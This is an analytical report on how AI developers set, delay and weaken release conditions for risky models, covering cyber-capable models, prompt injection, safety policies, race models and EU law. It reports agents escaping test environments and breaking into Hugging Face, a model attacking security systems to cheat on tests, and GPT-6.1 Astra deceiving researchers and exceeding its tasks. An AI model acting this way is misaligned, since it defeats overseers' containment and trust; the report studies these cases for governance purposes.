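In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it aimed to make models of this class widely available once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

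Anthropic waited about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This reduced the danger by keeping many of the riskiest requests away from its strongest model, but some users got weaker answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks remained possible, and the US government intervened over one that same month.

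### What the Astra delay depended on

OpenAI explained its delay of Astra in more detail. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models lower.

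Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that before the announcement, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. In one escape, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests, but the escapes cast doubt on OpenAI's ability to contain a stronger model.

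OpenAI applied separate conditions to different parts of its work:

- Internal work on Astra could continue only if it met stricter security rules. These included isolated test environments, limited network access, better protection of the model's weights and monitoring for dangerous actions.
- OpenAI would not start its largest planned training run until smaller runs had given it more evidence that its models behaved as intended.
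- It would release Astra only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, whether a criminal misused the model or the model took harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. So a condition written in advance did affect what OpenAI did, but how much is unclear. The Hugging Face break-in had already led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks, and the company might have tightened its rules after that incident even without a framework.

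In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Staff were expected to stop the monitored activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false.

The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days. The limited release came 27 days after the first announcement.

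Two results supported OpenAI's judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's training, so stopping those requests depended on other safeguards. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard tasks and the opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

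These are large improvements, but the second test checked for a repeat of a failure OpenAI already knew about. The company was still running its latest round of red-teaming when it announced that the safeguards were good enough. It had not published a pass mark beforehand, so outsiders could not check whether Astra had met one.

OpenAI also withheld part of the capability. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that the launch version would review and repair code but refuse more advanced work, such as writing a program to prove that an attack works. OpenAI at first reserved that work for a small group of testers. The company also warned that its safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

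*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than a "unilateral temporary pause". OpenAI had never presented the pause as anything more. On the day of the announcement, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) quoted Altman as saying "we need a little longer to do this safely" and "hopefully not too long". His statements leave open whether OpenAI would have kept waiting if the tests had gone badly.

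### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI called off the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported on 28 September in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists honesty among the tests it failed. The model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, which Gangwar (2026) relays in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

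OpenAI expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so canceling it meant giving up a valuable product. However, OpenAI still had a current model to sell, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and it had released two other models the week before.

OpenAI published its safety post for dots the day after that CBS News report. It went ahead with dots despite prompt injection, although it had stopped the other launch over dishonesty. One likely reason is that OpenAI could train a more honest version and retest it within months, whereas waiting for a fix for prompt injection would have kept dots off the market indefinitely.

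### Labels, headlines and erotica

Companies have also withheld single features while keeping the rest of a product available. In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. In January 2018 Tom Simonite of Wired tested the app with more than 40,000 animal pictures and found that it recognised many animals but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey".

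Five years later, Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of the New York Times found that the app still could not find gorillas. Google told them that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. The block prevented that particular insult, though it did not make the underlying model better at recognising people. It has probably lasted because few customers need to search their photographs for apes.

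In January 2025 Apple suspended AI summaries of notifications from news and entertainment apps, after one falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple's software had produced that summary in December 2024 by combining several BBC alerts, and the BBC complained. Apple said the summaries would return in a later update, after improvements.

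Apple brought the feature back in September 2025 as an option, with a warning that a summary might change the meaning of a headline. Language models still make such mistakes, so Apple had moved from withholding the feature to releasing it under the loosest kind of condition. The warning helps readers who turn on the summaries, but it does less for a news organisation whose name appears above a false headline.

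In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, once the company had introduced wider age checks. Those checks rely partly on an age-prediction model, which estimates whether a person is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. Any such model will mistake some teenagers for adults.

In December OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 because it wanted to improve age prediction first. In March it postponed the feature again to focus on work it considered more important. OpenAI had not specified how many age-prediction errors it would accept. Once OpenAI was also delaying the feature for other projects, outsiders could not tell whether the safety condition was still holding it back.

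### Internet voting

In *Securing the Vote* (2018), a committee of the US National Academies recommended that nobody use internet voting until "very robust guarantees" of security and verifiability existed. The committee knew of no technology that could provide them. Election offices, though, face much less competitive pressure than AI companies.

The difficulty comes from the secret ballot. If malicious software on a customer's phone alters a payment, the customer can spot it on a bank statement and the bank can refund the money. An election office must not know how anyone voted, so it cannot ask voters to confirm that its records match their choices. Researchers have designed ways for voters to check an encrypted vote, but the committee did not consider them ready for internet elections.

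In 2010, Washington, DC, invited the public to attack a planned online voting system for overseas voters before using it in an election. Alex Halderman and colleagues at the University of Michigan took almost complete control of the server within 48 hours and changed every vote. Officials did not notice for nearly two working days. The city dropped the online return of ballots and let these voters download a blank ballot to send back by other means.

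Most Americans still cannot vote online. An election office has no competitors to lose voters to if it refuses to offer internet voting, and it would be blamed if it offered it and an election were stolen. It also has a tested alternative in paper ballots. States are less strict where paper works less well, and more than half let some voters return ballots electronically, mainly soldiers and citizens abroad whose post might arrive too late. Estonia has offered online voting since 2005, so a lack of competitors does not guarantee that a government will wait.

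### Comparing the cases

| Case | Flaw | Condition for release | Public in advance? | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first agent | Prompt injection | Unknown | No | Unknown; launched three months after Anthropic's | Mitigations and a limited launch |
| Claude for Chrome | Prompt injection | Attack rates much closer to zero | Yes, without a number | About three months | A lower rate with a new model |
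| OpenAI's open-weight model | Users can remove the safeguards | More safety tests | Yes, without a pass mark | Under four weeks | A test of the model without safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Jailbreaks could release hacking skills | Safeguards against dangerous outputs | Yes, without a pass mark | About two months | A similar model with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks and unauthorised actions | Sufficient safeguards | Yes, without a pass mark | 27 days | OpenAI's own judgement |
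| GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and exceeding its task | Internal safety tests | No pass mark known | Release cancelled | Nothing; OpenAI dropped this version |
| Google Photos labels | Insulting errors about people | None stated | No | Nearly eight years at the last check | Nothing by May 2023 |
| Apple's news summaries | False headlines | Unspecified improvements | Yes, vaguely | About eight months | Return with a warning |
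| ChatGPT's adult content | Mistakes about age | Better age checks | Yes, without an error rate | At least three months past the first date | Nothing by March 2026 |
| US internet voting | Votes that nobody can verify | Robust guarantees | Yes | Since 2018 for most voters | Exceptions for some voters |

The conditions that lasted longest required the organisation to give up little. Google lost a few search terms, and election offices kept using paper. AI companies held back their most valuable products for weeks or a few months, and they usually had something else to sell in the meantime. Anthropic had other Claude models while it restricted Mythos, and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra when it cancelled the next version.

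The AI companies also set requirements they could expect to meet, such as better safeguards or a lower attack rate, and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Only the National Academies committee asked for something close to a fix, and it had no product to launch. The cases therefore give little reason to expect a company to keep a major product off the market for years because of a flaw like prompt injection.

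These cases are not a random sample. A company is more likely to announce a pause if it expects to resume, so short delays are easier to find than permanent ones. If a product team quietly abandoned an email agent because of prompt injection, outsiders may never have heard about it. The table also leaves out the many products that companies launched without delay despite known flaws, so we cannot use it to estimate how often companies wait. For the cases it includes, most of the evidence about motives comes from the companies or from unnamed staff, who may have wanted to make a delay look more principled than it was.

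## Why do conditions weaken under competition?

A company that holds a product back may lose customers to a rival that launches. This can push both to launch even when each would be better off if both waited.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies have each built an email agent with the same unfixed flaw. Each must decide whether to launch now or wait for better safeguards. The payoffs below are invented and show each company's profit after it pays for any damage the flaw causes.

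| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A launches** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by launching, whatever B does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B waits, and 3 instead of 2 if B launches. The same is true for B, so both launch and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

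Launching yields 1 more than waiting whether or not the rival launches, so a penalty above 1 makes waiting the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a company whose rival waits gets 4.5 from launching and 5 from waiting. If its rival launches, it gets 1.5 from launching and 2 from waiting. Both companies therefore wait, and neither incurs the penalty.

The penalty has to apply to both companies. Suppose only A publicly promises to wait, and breaking the promise would reduce its payoff by 1.5 through lost reputation. A keeps its promise, B launches, and A ends up with 2 instead of the 3 it would have had without the promise.

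A promise to match the rival can work better. If A will wait only as long as B does, B can't expect to keep the market to itself. Suppose B launches and A takes a share *t* of the period to respond. B then gets 6*t* + 3(1 − *t*), which is more than the 5 it gets by waiting only if *t* is above two-thirds. B will therefore wait if it believes A will respond sooner than that. But A has to be able to see what B is doing, and a product on sale is easier to observe than safeguards inside a company.

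### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a more detailed version of this game, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids a disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

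Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the chance of avoiding disaster, the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower could instead cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, win the race and expect about *s* − *d*. The follower gains by doing this if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader cannot be safer than that without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead reduces that chance to 20%.

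In the model, more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about each other's capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to gamble. This is a problem for any condition that requires companies to watch each other closely. However, the result concerns only knowledge of capabilities, and learning that a rival has strong safeguards might instead reassure a company.

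*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists trust among five factors that help companies cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs, such as how much a company gains by exploiting a cautious rival. Trust makes no difference in the email game, because launching has the higher payoff whatever the other company does. But suppose bad publicity reduces the payoff for launching alone from 6 to 4. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 2 + 3*q* to A and launching is worth 3 + *q*. A should wait if *q* is above one-half, so a believable assurance from B could be enough to make A wait without any penalty.

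A penalty can also do harm. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models a race in which developers choose between safe work and faster, unsafe work, and copy whatever succeeds for others. In a short race, developers choose safety on their own if the risk of disaster is high enough. If the risk is low, everyone gains from the faster work and a rule against it would be a mistake. Unsafe work spreads to everyone's detriment only when the risk is between these levels. A company with an unfixed flaw may not know which situation it is in.

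Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of today's AI industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If B is such a company in the email game, it might get only 2 when both companies wait, perhaps because a freeze would keep it in second place. B would then prefer both launching to both waiting, so A's promise to match its choice would not persuade it to wait. A penalty would have to exceed 4 to stop B from launching alone.

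These models' results follow from the payoffs their creators chose, so none of them shows how real companies behave. The models are most useful for working out what a condition needs to survive competition, and comparing that with the conditions companies wrote.

### The first escape clauses

An escape clause lets a company relax its commitment in stated circumstances, usually because of what a competitor does. METR proposed one in its 2023 introduction to responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes. It would let a company continue if competitors' work posed an unacceptable risk and the company had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

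The clause in Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, was narrower. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, trace how the clause changed.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to invest significantly in urging the US government to act. The first version had required a threat of imminent catastrophe, but now a competitor's ordinary progress could be enough. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although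 the clause was in a footnote and many readers thought the promise was firm.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Its first framework had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical" model if a competitor had already released something similar.

The clause has limits that this summary leaves out. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first meet four conditions:

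- It rigorously confirms that the risk has actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The public acknowledgement is the strongest of these conditions, because it prevents OpenAI from using the clause in secret. OpenAI also promises to share information that supports its claim to be more protective. But it makes the other judgements itself, and two of the conditions may restrict it very little when they matter most.

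Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a competitor's stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 65% and still be more protective than the competitor. This might add little to the overall risk, since attackers can already use the competitor's model. If the competitor had a similar clause, it could then cite OpenAI's lower standard when reviewing its own. Each company would be responding to a real change in the other's behaviour, and both could end up with weak safeguards.

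### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, from 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund note that it removed language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Protection against the theft of model weights by state-backed attackers is now only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

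The current version, 3.4, also has three commitments that depend on competitors. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
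- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection. It will delay as needed until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay.

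None of these requires a delay if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is the situation in the email game and the one where a promise to wait would disadvantage it most. A single careless company cancels the commitment to match careful ones, because the evidence has to cover every relevant competitor. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to choose one.

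Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now begins with weaker requirements for future models and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. As a result, when nobody knows what competitors are doing, the weaker requirements stay in place instead of the strong ones.

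### Competitors' releases and marginal risk

A competitor's release can reduce a waiting company's sales and weaken its safety argument for waiting. If people can already buy a product with the same flaw, the company may argue that its own launch adds little further harm, known as marginal risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

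One company can sensibly consider marginal risk, but that risk can compound across an industry. Suppose a rule allows each new model to increase existing risk by up to 10%. If ten releases each add the full 10%, the risk grows to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original, even though every company has obeyed the rule. A limit on total risk of 1.5 times the original would have stopped the fifth release.

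Anthropic's policy partly protects against this. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it must also explain the comparison with competitors, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers could then see the overall risk rising, but no fixed limit would stop the increase.

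The argument also works better for some flaws than for others. A terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second. But with prompt injection, every new agent exposes its own users' accounts. If one company's email agent puts a million inboxes at risk, another company's can put a million more at risk. A launch adds less risk only to the extent that its users would otherwise have had a similar agent from another company. An email company therefore has less reason than a maker of dangerous biology models to excuse itself by pointing to a competitor.

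### Pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

If a condition would be expensive to apply, a company has a reason to decide that it doesn't apply. Suppose a company's policy requires a pause once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, and the pause would cost $9 billion. If the model has crossed the threshold and the company says nothing, it can expect to lose $10 billion through accidents and lost trust. On these invented figures, declaring is less expensive than saying nothing only if the company is more than 90% sure that the model has crossed the threshold. If declaring required $1 billion of extra safety work instead of a pause, it would be less expensive whenever the company was more than 10% sure.

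Competition discourages a company from making a declaration because customers may leave during the pause. The company is also likely to undercount the harm from staying silent, since much of it would fall on other people. These pressures can affect the result even if nobody lies. When the tests are ambiguous, for example, a manager can ask for one more study, and the company can sell the model in the meantime.

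Karnofsky admits that he felt this pressure under the old policy and considers it one of the main reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic describes the ambiguity behind it. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the risk unclear, and newer models were available by the time longer laboratory studies finished.

One later case somewhat supports the idea that lighter consequences make a declaration easier. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Under the old policy, such an announcement could have forced a pause.

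However, Anthropic made the announcement in an amended prospectus for investors. A company can face legal action for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, which may explain Anthropic's candour better than the new policy does.

Outsiders who would lose nothing from a pause can also reduce the pressure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out five days before the announcement. METR had seen a private version of the report and other confidential data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed it. An outside reviewer with this much access might catch a late declaration, although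 METR could not make Anthropic change its decision.

### Terms that change near the deadline

A company can also formally keep a promise while changing what it requires. This is easiest when the original terms are vague, because the company can present the change as a clarification. Some clarifications are necessary, so the timing of a change alone does not prove that the company was trying to avoid its promise.

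Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed several times. The old policy included a threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

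Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

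The February change removed a requirement just as Anthropic was finding it hard to show that the requirement did not apply. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues. If the company was trying to avoid declaring that it had met the new threshold, it did so only until November, when it made that declaration.

Earlier versions show the same tendency on a smaller scale. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls. One was that it had finished a round of tests late, and it afterward lengthened the interval between tests. Another was that its tests in one area were not designed to provide the required safety buffer, which was meant to give warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a looser requirement, arguing that nobody could yet measure one reliably.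 In March 2025, it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

OpenAI's framework leaves more room for interpretation because it only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, objects that the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not say how much assurance is needed. A company that has not defined the required level can accept less assurance when a competitor launches without changing its framework.

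### The dispute over dropping the promise to pause

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, defends version 3.0 as an improvement and not merely a concession. He argues that the old rule distorted Anthropic's judgement about thresholds and pushed it towards safeguards that it could not build in time. He also doubts that a pause by one company would do much good. There may be a long period when a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet persuade others that they are dangerous. If it paused then, it might seem to be raising a false alarm, while its competitors carried on.

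Critics had understood the old policy very differently. Some said Anthropic's employees had repeatedly told them it was binding, and that people had chosen jobs on that basis. They argued that if Anthropic intended to keep its promise only as long as its competitors did the same, it could have said so prominently. They also objected that a company has not really committed to a rule if it can rewrite it when following it becomes difficult. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

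Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would prevent it from doing useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think an honest statement is better than a promise the company would not keep.

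They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government action, and they doubt that admitting to a high risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. In their view, whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

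Karnofsky's argument is strong against a promise that would stop the whole company for years, but weaker as a reason to have so few firm promises. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could keep by itself, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for its most capable models. Anthropic could also let outsiders decide when a model has crossed a threshold, which would address the distortion in that judgment while keeping the consequences of crossing.

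In the email game, A could keep a promise alone if breaking it would cost more than B's customers are worth to A. The assumed costs are 1.5 for breaking the promise and 1 for waiting, so A keeps its promise but loses money by having made it. A promise only to limit whom the agent may write to might cost A 0.2 in sales, so it would be much easier to make and to defend to shareholders, even if no competitor followed.

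### How much did competition matter?

Companies often gave more than one reason for weakening a condition, and competition was not always among them.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Likely part played by competition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three (2024) | Rushed tests were worse | Unclear |
| Anthropic widens its escape clause (2024) | Others might pass thresholds without equal safeguards | Direct |
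| OpenAI adds its clause on competitors (2025) | Others' releases could raise the existing risk | Direct |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard (2025) | The threats did not require this protection | Possible, since a launch was due that month |
| Anthropic drops the implied promise to pause (2026) | Collective action, unclear evidence, politics and requirements it could not meet alone | Large, but not the only cause |

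The last change is the hardest to explain. In the policy, Anthropic attributed it to a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was preparing for a problem it expected. Karnofsky says the main reason was to correct design flaws, and he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

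Some of the old requirements would have been out of reach even without competitors. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". A company with no competitors could have waited until it became possible, but competition made waiting much harder.

Politics also contributed to the weakening of conditions. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to act, so that it would not have to implement the most demanding safeguards alone. By February 2026 it thought policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Williams and Freund reply that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it appears to be doing.

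Later events suggest that competition does not always keep a company from pausing. In February 2026, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy of this kind. In August, OpenAI paused training for two weeks, which was its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause may be too short to count against Karnofsky's prediction, and the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a reason to stop other than its framework.

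Anthropic then went further than its written commitments clearly required. In June it had warned that a company slowing down alone could make things less safe if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. As of early December, it was unclear whether the pause would last if competitors launched stronger models.

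Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that companies need to slow down. The pause therefore covers releases and not all development. Armstrong and colleagues' model offers one possible explanation for the pause, since a company with a larger lead can take more safety precautions and still stay ahead. The pause would also fit Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead, if Anthropic believed that it was.

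Amodei also thinks competition can strengthen safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He accepts that commercial pressure in the opposite direction is very real.

The spread of safety frameworks gives him some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have them. But copying a framework costs a company much less than delaying a product. Companies may compete for staff by looking responsible and still launch as soon as their competitors do.

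### Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

In the most systematic study so far, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

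These scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. A company may protect its weights well but publish nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The study also does not show whether competition caused the low scores. But if a company discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promises, and it faces few consequences for breaking them.

A promise to publish a document by a certain date is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. In early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic. By that count, at least four of the 16 still had none a year after the deadline, even though writing one would not have required them to delay anything.

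Anthropic's newer approach relies on public goals that do not bind it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one that the company set in February. It aimed to become at least as good, by January 2027, at finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reports that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes it had run between April and September. By April it had also completed two other goals, including the launch of ambitious security research projects.

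This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can make progress towards a realistic goal without threatening to stop its own work. However, Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results. It was also moderately confident from the start that it could meet the jailbreak goal, so its success is weak evidence of what it would do if a goal required it to give up a launch.

Anthropic's policy now provides for an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The reviewer could determine whether a Risk Report came out on time, but would not assess whether the safeguards were good enough. The reviewer would also have little to check in a condition that doesn't specify a number, such as the one Anthropic set for its browser agent.

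## Can law or agreement hold a condition in place?

A rule that binds every competitor removes the fear that a rival will launch first. In the email game, such a rule works if the penalty for launching exceeds what a company gains from launching. Few existing rules set a condition for deploying an agent with an unfixed flaw. Most either require a company to follow conditions it wrote itself or use broad terms that nobody has yet applied to prompt injection.

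### The EU's rule on known vulnerabilities

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, comes closest of any law to requiring a fix. Its key wording, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025), is that products must "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The requirement holds only "where applicable" and "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" that each manufacturer must carry out.

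The Act is in force, but most of its obligations apply only from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A company already selling an agent by then has to meet the requirement only if it later makes a substantial modification, though letting a drafting agent send email might well count as one. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must now give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. If manufacturers treat successful injections as reportable, regulators will start to get data on real attacks, which laboratory tests cannot provide.

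The Act covers a product and any remote processing that its manufacturer designed and that the product needs to work. It therefore covers an AI browser that people install, including the maker's own model running in a data centre. It probably doesn't cover an agent that people reach only through a website, because a separate directive deals with cloud services. The same email agent could therefore face different rules depending on whether its users install an app. The main duties also don't apply to free open-source software that nobody makes money from, which could exempt a project like OpenClaw.

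The Act lists browsers as "important" products. Their makers may assess their own compliance only if they follow recognised European standards or an equivalent. Otherwise an independent body must assess it.

### Would prompt injection count?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and counts a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. Prompt injection in a general email agent fits both definitions, and companies that sell such agents have publicly called the problem unsolved. Read literally, the rule would keep these agents off the EU market until someone finds a fix. A manufacturer could argue against that reading in three ways.

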